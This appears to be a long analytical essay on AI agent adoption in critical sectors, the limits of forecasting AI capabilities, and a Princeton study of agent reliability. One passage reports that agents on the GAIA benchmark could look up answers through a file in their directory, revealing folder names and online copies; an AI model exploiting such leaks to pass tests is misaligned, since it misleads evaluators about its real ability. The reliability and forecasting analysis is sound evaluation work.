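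OpenAI's data on its own agent, Codex, shows rapid but very uneven growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, found that weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex in a given four-week period, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation and almost everyone at OpenAI. More than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, though this counts the tasks people requested, not those the agent finished.

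AI companies often cite the share of their code that AI writes, but this figure is self-reported and a poor measure of what the AI is authorized to do. In April 2025, for example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at well over 30%, but he was counting code in which people had accepted AI suggestions, so a person had approved all of it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a study of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which estimates that 22% to 29% of them use coding agents. These agents often run on a developer's laptop with the developer's own access rights, so they may be able to delete anything the developer can.

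Agents outside programming are newer. OpenAI introduced personal agents called "dots" in September 2026. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), they run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar without being prompted, and can sign in to websites if the user allows it. They can also buy things if the user confirms each payment. Dots are on by default in workplaces with ChatGPT's Enterprise plan.

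Few organisations seem ready to supervise AI agents. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI, almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, and only one in five claimed to have a mature system for governing them (cited in Jackson, 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND).

### Criticality

Anthropic also rated the risk of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About half of the actions were software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed impossible to undo. Claude made these ratings, and Anthropic cannot see what happens further along in its customers' systems. Some of the riskiest actions, such as moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory, may have been simulations.

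A rate of 0.8% is still 8,000 irreversible actions in every million. Most are probably no worse than an email to the wrong customer, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many are worse.

Finance has better records than most critical sectors. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024, before agents were common. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The firms rated 62% of uses as having low importance to the business and 16% as having high importance. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, accounted for 17% of uses. The rest was older machine learning, with models trained for one narrow job such as flagging a suspicious card payment.

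In the United States, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in spring 2026, compared with 19.8% of all businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The report doesn't break down AI uses by importance. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked much of the data they needed.

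The difference between old and new AI is clearest in medical devices. By January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. A typical one looks for one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan. In October 2023, when its list had about 700 devices, the FDA said that none of them used a large language model. A hospital may rely heavily on such devices, but they do not use the models whose time horizons METR plots.

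Little data exists on how widely AI is used in industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in these systems. The principles treat older machine learning and language models separately, and advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. This advice shows what worries the agencies, but not how many operators have let language models make such decisions.

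The gap between claims and data is widest for power grids. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion piece by the security analyst Anna Corsaro, asserts that AI is entering the "operational core" of American infrastructure at an unprecedented pace. She writes that utilities use it to balance loads and spot anomalies, and that emergency call centres use it to sort incoming reports. She gives no figures and doesn't distinguish language models from the kind of forecasting programs that grid operators have used for decades. She may be right that adoption is growing, but her piece doesn't show what share of utilities use AI in these ways.

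### Do safety-critical fields adopt slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them, and argue that adoption moves as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. A company can sell a new AI model the day after finishing it, but a hospital that adopts the model still has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is liable.

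Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still, because regulators demand evidence and good results in testing often disappear in use. They cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did much worse in hospitals than its developer had claimed. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting something the doctor already suspected. They also point out that many tools that inform decisions about people's lives still use decades-old statistical methods.

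The figures from British finance and the figure of 1.5 hours a week both fit this account well. If this account is right, the integration premise fails where it matters most, because the fastest-growing AI is spreading mainly through work in which mistakes do little harm.

The main counterargument is that AI can enter a critical service, for example through a supplier, without anyone there deciding to adopt it. A third of the AI uses in the British survey came from outside firms. *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 54% of the Goldman Sachs businesses that use AI use features inside software they already had, such as the accounting program QuickBooks. Such a feature can arrive in a routine update, with no committee review to delay it.

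Staff also bring AI into their workplaces. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found workers using AI at some firms that had not formally adopted it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of the owners who use AI have no formal policy on how employees may use it. Even a water company that bans AI outright may still run programs built from GitHub projects that coding agents have contributed to.

Corsaro describes a slower route, in which operators get used to an AI tool's recommendations until the tool makes the decisions in practice. Official surveys would miss this. If a bank employee approved 97% of a model's recommendations with as little thought as some developers seem to give Claude Code's requests, the bank could still truthfully report that a person makes every decision.

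I would not treat all of these routes as the same kind of dependence, and the reply is weaker where they differ. If every coding agent stopped working tomorrow, the water company's pumps would keep running, because the agent helped write the program but doesn't run it. The program could still have a hidden flaw, but the company can test for that before installing it. An emergency call centre that sorts calls with a supplier's language model is in a worse position, because if the model goes down, that centre and every other centre using it lose the sorting.

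A cautious organisation cannot keep AI out just by adopting it slowly, because AI also arrives through suppliers' products. This does not show that AI already controls much that is critical, and adoption surveys cannot settle that question, however many firms they cover. Operators could find out by testing. Hospitals, for example, already test their backup generators by switching to them on a quiet day, and they could likewise switch off their suppliers' AI features for an hour and record what stops working.

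## Whether new capabilities can be foreseen

A hospital can switch off an AI feature for an hour to see what depends on it, but it cannot run that test on a model nobody has built yet, so planning for next year's models requires a forecast. Developers can very accurately forecast only one quantity, how well a language model of a given size will predict text. This forecast is much less useful than one might hope for predicting what the model will be able to do.

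### A law for the average error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. Its loss on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average loss. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of e² ≈ 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if about 7.4 tokens were equally likely.

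In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described the loss with a formula, known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. Researchers estimate the constants from small models, then calculate the loss of a large model before training it. For example, if α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in N halves the second term.

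Ganguli and colleagues' early paper on this problem, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), argues that models such as GPT-3 combine a predictable loss over a broad range of text with specific capabilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict. It also argues that the predictable loss makes the unpredictability more troublesome, because a company that knows a bigger model will be better overall has a good reason to build it quickly, but cannot anticipate what will happen once people use it.

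The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to an arithmetic problem, and a model learns to add. Its probability for the right digit rises from 5% to 90%, which cuts the loss on those tokens from about 3 to about 0.1. The average over all text falls by only about 0.0003, which is too small to notice on a chart.

*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity in initial training has improved over time, and has proposed using this measure to pace AI development. A regulator who adopted it could track how fast models were improving at predicting text in general, but would need other tests to find out whether they had gained a specific ability, such as breaking into a bank's computer systems.

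### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) argued that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On several tests, including arithmetic, models scored close to chance up to a certain size and then improved steeply. If abilities do appear this way, testing smaller models would not reveal them in advance.

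Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring could produce the sudden jumps in ability. Many tests give credit only when the entire answer is right. When the researchers rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic with a measure that gave credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a gradual improvement.

If an answer takes n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting every step right is pⁿ.

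| Accuracy per step | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 2 in 10 billion |
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.98, an increase of less than a quarter, the rate of fully correct 20-step answers rises almost sixtyfold. Someone who tracked accuracy per step would therefore have foreseen an ability that seemed to appear suddenly to someone who tracked only complete answers.

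The example does not settle which measure people should care about, and users often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in a 20-digit account number does not reach the intended account. For the person sending it, the jump from 1% to 67% is real even though its cause was gradual.

The metric explanation makes such jumps predictable in principle, but their timing is still hard to predict. A model passes 50% on a 20-step task when its error rate per step falls to 3.4%, and on a 100-step task when it falls to 0.7%. If the error rate halves every year, the second date comes 2.3 years after the first. Even a forecaster who knows the trend exactly will be unsure of the date by more than two years if they don't know whether an attack on a company's network takes 20 steps or 100. Steps in real work also aren't independent, since a model may correct an earlier mistake,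 or build on it and get everything afterwards wrong.

Faster progress narrows this uncertainty. If the error rate halved every six months, the two dates would be less than 14 months apart. But the company would also have half as long to prepare, which is a different problem from being unable to foresee the attack.

The metric explanation doesn't fit some results. If every step becomes more accurate, the rate of complete answers can only rise, yet researchers have found tasks on which larger models do worse before they do better, and others on which they improve and then decline. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) mentions both patterns and describes the nature of sudden jumps as still under debate. Its experiments vary the number of skills an agent can choose from instead of the size of the model. As the list grows, the change in performance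 depends on how easily the agent confuses the skills with one another. A company may therefore change what an agent can do by adding two similar tools, without changing the model, and forecasts of the next model would not cover that.

### Predicting the score on a particular test

More recent work tries to forecast individual test scores directly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) summarises the results so far. In controlled experiments, accuracy often follows a simple power law in the computing power used for training, as the loss does. The relationship is much noisier across models that different companies built in different ways. One remedy is to predict the loss from computing power, then the test score from the loss. Another is to identify the tasks that improve regularly and forecast only those. This works well for those tasks but gives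 no forecast for the others, which may include the ones people are worried about.

The same paper mentions that training a model on the kind of task in a test can make its scores appear more predictable. Similarly, if every school drills its pupils on last year's exam paper, their marks may closely follow the hours of teaching, but this doesn't help anyone predict how they will handle an unfamiliar problem.

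*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts a model's score from both its training compute and the amount of text it receives with a question, known as context. A model that fails on a bare question may succeed when it also gets the relevant documents, so training compute alone cannot determine its score. The paper's formula predicted the performance of two versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, and held across a thousandfold range of training compute and a ten-thousandfold range of context length. These were small models that researchers had ample time to study, so the result is weak evidence that the formula could predict the performance of a new flagship model.

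*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network rather than a single formula to predict accuracy, because performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

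That is impressive accuracy for a benchmark score, but an equally small error in accuracy per step would matter much more. A model that reached 0.96 instead of 0.98 would get 44% of 20-step answers right instead of 67%. The method also needs an existing test and results from earlier in the model's training, so it cannot forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test, which are the ones that worried Ganguli and colleagues.

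### How forecasters have done

People can also forecast by judgement, and AI progress has often surprised them. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that AI matched people on many new benchmarks much sooner than expected, including science questions that take experts hours to answer even with Google. Written forecasts with probabilities are better evidence than reports of surprise, because they can be wrong in either direction.

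In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. This suggests that a government cannot get much better forecasts simply by choosing one group over the other, though AI experts may still have an advantage in their own field, since the questions were not all about AI.

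In FRI's regular survey of AI experts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for 15 years. In November 2026, thezvi wrote that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of these problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic had reportedly shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A passing remark in a newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. If the claim is true, the experts' forecast was probably too slow, though it's also possible that the forecast was sound and an unlikely event happened early.

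The Forecasting Research Institute concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts also disagreed a lot. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Still, the vast majority of the forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

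Extending a measured trend doesn't always work better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how well they carry out cyberattacks on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May 2026, placed that spring's newest models above the institute's trend. This could be a single jump or the start of faster growth, and only later models can show which. In either case, a company that had planned its defences around the old trend would have been late.

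*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that looked too low within seven weeks. In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By March, she expected more than 100 hours by December.

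METR's November figure was about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. This is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess, so her first forecast was too slow and she may have overcorrected. However, METR had changed the tasks by November, and there was still a month to go.

Forecasts of a slowdown have not come true so far either. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early-2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and could not keep doing so once that share was large. METR's latest rate is still about tenfold a year, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027 and could yet prove right.

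The clearest forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes its projection that by now agents would complete software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. He calculates that it overestimated the length of the real research tasks agents can do by more than a hundredfold. METR's tests are kinder to AI than real work is, but a working week is well short of months on them too. (The projection belonged to a scenario of very fast progress, so missing it is a smaller failure than missing a central estimate.)

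### Forecasting the speed of research itself

How much AI will speed up AI research is harder to forecast than any test score, because the speedup affects all the other trends. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to smaller expected gains in research speed before full automation. Eleven months later, METR published an estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

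Few people close to the subject expected this acceleration. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR's team did not anticipate a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so even his highest figure matches the low end of METR's range. The newsletter also puts METR's estimate several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. If that is right, the scenario predicted too early which tasks agents could complete and too late how much they would speed up research.

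Even the current pace of AI progress was hard to judge. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models were yet making two years' progress in one, according to Rodriguez. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public report with internal data and judged that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Forecasters outside the company were at a greater disadvantage, because the acceleration is much less visible in Anthropic's released models than in its unreleased ones.

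An earlier survey, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a larger acceleration. The forecasts concerned "effective compute", the computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model with older methods, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Participants estimated the chance that it would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

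METR's twofold estimate doesn't show which group was right, because it concerns one company's benchmark scores rather than effective compute, and the deadline is still two years away. But the survey found that the groups' medians were close, at 20.5% and 18%, when they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. This gives planners an observation that both groups would treat as a warning.

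The superforecasters and experts remained far apart about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median superforecaster gave a probability below 0.5% and the median expert one above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. With 18 participants the exact numbers are unreliable, but the medians differ more than thirtyfold. Better forecasts of capability would not have resolved the disagreement, because the superforecasters doubted that even very capable AI could quickly overcome physical obstacles such as the need to build power stations.

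Among the forecasts with a reasonably clear outcome, Cotra's January median, the FRI panel's view of benchmarks, the British cyber trend and Greenblatt's speed-up were too slow. *AI 2027* predicted that task length would grow faster than it did. According to Naam's figures, anyone who used METR's trend to predict real work inside AI companies also expected progress to be too fast. These six cases show that forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, but they can't give an error rate, because they are not a random sample and people write more about forecasts that fail.

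### The trend and the specific ability

The aggregate trend is the predictable part of AI progress, at least for a year or so ahead. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024. But small uncertainties about the growth rate compound over time. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months increases about 100-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 4.3 months increases about 48-fold. The trend can also change, as it seems to have done at Anthropic. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR changed its view of possible obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in the conclusion.

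The date and form of a specific ability are much harder to predict. Rodriguez illustrates Anthropic's acceleration with two periods that had about equal progress by METR's estimate. Between late 2023 and late 2025, Claude went from a chatbot that could not look at a photograph to an agent that Anthropic said could program for more than 30 hours. A year later, in the second period, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the amount of progress in the second period without foreseeing that proof.

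In more ordinary work, too, an average success rate doesn't show which tasks AI agents will do well. The agents at OpenAI succeed more than twice as often at monitoring a training run as at launching one, and a manager who knew only their average success rate in advance could not have known which of these jobs to give them.

Cotra suggests that a smooth trend in the time horizon could hide an abrupt change in how much work organisations can hand over to AI agents. Most projects that take a team months consist of smaller pieces, so an agent that could reliably finish any two-week piece might work through a project of almost any length if other agents divided up the work and kept records. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. If it works even for some projects, the move from two-week tasks to year-long ones would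 depend on how well people organise the agents, and the trend would not show when that move was near.

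## Whether more capable agents are more reliable

Splitting a long project among AI agents works only if each agent dependably finishes its piece or a manager knows which pieces to check. An agent's accuracy doesn't show which pieces need checking. But if more accurate agents were also more reliable, growing capability would by itself make AI easier to predict, which would count against the foresight premise.

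Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether more capable agents are more reliable, using models released over about two years. They found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved only a little.

### Four dimensions of reliability

The study divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when given the same task again. Robustness is whether it keeps working when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks the rules and how much harm that does.

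Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 1. The overall reliability score averages the first three and leaves out safety, so that the average doesn't hide rare disasters. The separate safety score can still hide them. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a grave one in 1% of tasks.

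### Two agents with 80% accuracy

The researchers measure outcome consistency by running each task several times and recording the share of attempts that succeed, p. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds exactly half the time.

Suppose one agent always solves the same eight tasks in ten, while another has an 80% chance of solving each.

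| | Always the same eight in ten | 80% chance on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Solves a task in all of five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Solves a task in at least one of five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on simulated customer service for a shop. The model solved 61% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have solved only 2% of the tasks all eight times.

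The last row of the table shows that inconsistency can be useful. If a program can easily check the result, the second agent is better, because its user can run it again until it succeeds. An airline can't do that with refunds, because the agent may pay the wrong person on its first attempt.

The study's preprint reports lower consistency figures because its formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the attempts didn't all agree. The researchers corrected the formula for the final version. With only five attempts, the corrected score is slightly too high, because a few attempts often look more uniform than the agent really is. The second agent above would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

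### Measuring confidence

The study uses three measures of predictability. For calibration, the researchers group tasks by the agent's stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and subtract the average gap from 1. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities and is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

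The three measures can disagree a lot, as they do for these agents that all have 80% accuracy.

| Confidence the agent reports | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every task | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 90% on its successes, 20% on its failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The agent in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which results to check. The agent in the third row is less well calibrated but far more useful, because a manager could catch every failure by having a person check the results with confidence below 50%. The study uses the Brier score as its overall measure of predictability.

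The researchers asked for the agent's confidence only after it had finished the task, so they measured whether an agent can recognise a bad result, not whether anyone could have foreseen it. That is enough if a person reviews the work before it takes effect, but a report of low confidence can't prevent an action the agent has already taken, such as cancelling a customer's flight.

### How the researchers tested the agents

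The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each ran on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

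The agents attempted every task five times. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of data such as dates, and made some of the agents' tools fail. They used GPT-4o to check whether an agent had broken a rule. Where possible, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word selection, so the remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and server load. People who leave the randomness on may see less consistent behaviour.

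While preparing the final version, the team found that agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, describes three routes. A file in the agent's directory contained the correct answer, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and copies of the answers were available online. The team closed all three routes.

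### What improved and what did not

On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These are the scores of three of the agents.

| | Least accurate | Most accurate | Most reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Consistency, all measures | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
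| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 67% | 99% | 98% |

Newer models follow rules much better, though wrong charges and refunds remain their most common violation. Calibration has also improved, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models, but every model was still severely overconfident on τ-bench.

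Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model can therefore get better at estimating its overall success rate without getting better at identifying which answers it got wrong. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks are easier to judge because there are only a few possible actions and the customer's replies may reveal a mistake.

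Consistency has improved little. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing power they use varies a lot between attempts, especially on GAIA. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways of solving a problem, which makes their attempts differ more.

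Most agents scored near the maximum for robustness to failing tools, but the test was mild. The test software chose one call in five for a fault, then retried it up to three times with a rising chance of success. According to the paper's pseudocode, only about 2% of calls ended in a fault that the agent had to deal with. Rewording the instructions was a harder test, and several models did markedly worse on GAIA when questions contained typing errors and abbreviations. Rewording a research question can send an agent to entirely different websites, while a refund request leads to one of a few possible actions however it is worded.

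### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Among the tracker's 15 agents, the more accurate ones tend to be more reliable. Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Rabanser and colleagues claim only that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

That claim depends on comparing two scales that have no common unit. From the lowest score to the highest, accuracy rises by 63 percentage points and reliability by only 0.18, but reliability looks almost stagnant partly because it starts at 0.69 and cannot exceed 1. The two can also be compared by how far each closes its gap to a perfect score. The gap in accuracy shrinks by 76%, from 83.3% to 20%, and the gap in reliability shrinks by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by much less.

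Part of the rise in reliability also follows automatically from the rise in accuracy. The most accurate agent's overall score is 0.16 higher than the least accurate agent's, and about four-fifths of that difference comes from predictability. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its calibration and Brier score both equal its accuracy, so they improve whenever it gets more answers right. The most accurate agent is very close to this pattern, with 80.0% accuracy, a calibration of 0.80, a Brier score of 0.81 and discrimination barely better than guessing. It may be wrong less often than the older models without being any better at judging its own work.

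The most reliable agent's reported confidence does help a user decide what to check. It scored 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination, whereas always reporting 100% would have given it 0.75 and 0.50. But it is slightly less accurate than the agent whose confidence helps so little, so a company choosing between them by accuracy alone would pick the one whose mistakes are harder to catch.

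Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is zero at 50% accuracy and rises as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction, reaching 0.36 at 80% and 0.44 at 16.7%. The least accurate agent has a consistency of 0.80 partly because it fails most tasks every time. The lowest outcome consistency on the tracker, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

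As models improve, the outcome of an individual task can therefore become less predictable before it becomes more predictable. A weak model always fails the task, a better one sometimes succeeds, and a very good one always succeeds. Users would see more consistent results if they gave the best model the same work as before. But they also give better models harder work, including tasks the models have only begun to manage, and success on those tasks varies most from one attempt to the next.

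Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The team also tested agents on each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on another benchmark with a scaffold that used Claude Code than with the HAL team's own. Reliability might change as much, but the study did not test Claude Code or Codex.

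The study's evidence is strongest for the newest models on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable. If greater accuracy brought greater reliability, their reliability should have risen too, whatever units are used to measure the two.

### Would enough accuracy make reliability irrelevant?

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can correctly report 100% confidence every time. One could therefore argue that reliability needs to be measured separately only for now, because at 99% accuracy people might tolerate unpredictable failures in the remaining 1% of cases.

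In *New Paper*, their post introducing the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this might turn out to be right. They reply that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before its reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

Repeated tasks show why the threshold might be that high. Suppose an airline's agent handles a hundred similar requests and its failures are random. It would handle all hundred without an error 37% of the time at 99% accuracy, 90% at 99.9%, and 99.9% at 99.999%. An agent with 99% accuracy that always failed on the same 1% of requests would be much easier to manage, because the airline could find those requests in testing and give them to its staff.

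The researchers also argue that agents will stay well short of perfect accuracy because people keep designing harder benchmarks. This reply is weaker because a harder benchmark doesn't make an existing job harder. An agent could handle an airline's refunds correctly 99.9% of the time while still failing half of the latest benchmark. For narrow, repetitive work, the objection could be right long before agents are reliable in general.

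How soon that happens depends on how reliability improves. In the same post, Rabanser and colleagues say they consider linear improvement implausible, although they note that a straight line through their preprint's results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. OpenAI's internal data give their doubts some support. Between March and October, the estimated length of tasks completed with 50% success more than doubled, while the length at 80% success hardly grew.

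How accurate an agent needs to be also depends on whether anyone checks its work, so reliability can become more important even if the model stays the same. A programmer can use a coding assistant that is right 90% of the time, because they read its suggestions before accepting them. If the company then lets the assistant act without approval, the 10% it gets wrong goes straight into the company's software.

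### Longer tasks

Tasks on τ-bench take a person only minutes, but developers increasingly want agents to work for longer. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long they estimated a person would need, and each model attempted every task three times.

| Estimated time for a person | Average success on one attempt |
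|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

The type of work mattered more than its length. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score for programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An agent may need only four to eight actions for a document task that takes a person 45 minutes or more, but 15 to 25 for a programming task of the same length. An agent that can turn a long report into a table may therefore be a poor choice for an equally long programming job.

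Success on short tasks did not reliably predict success on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both succeeded about 75% of the time on the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%.

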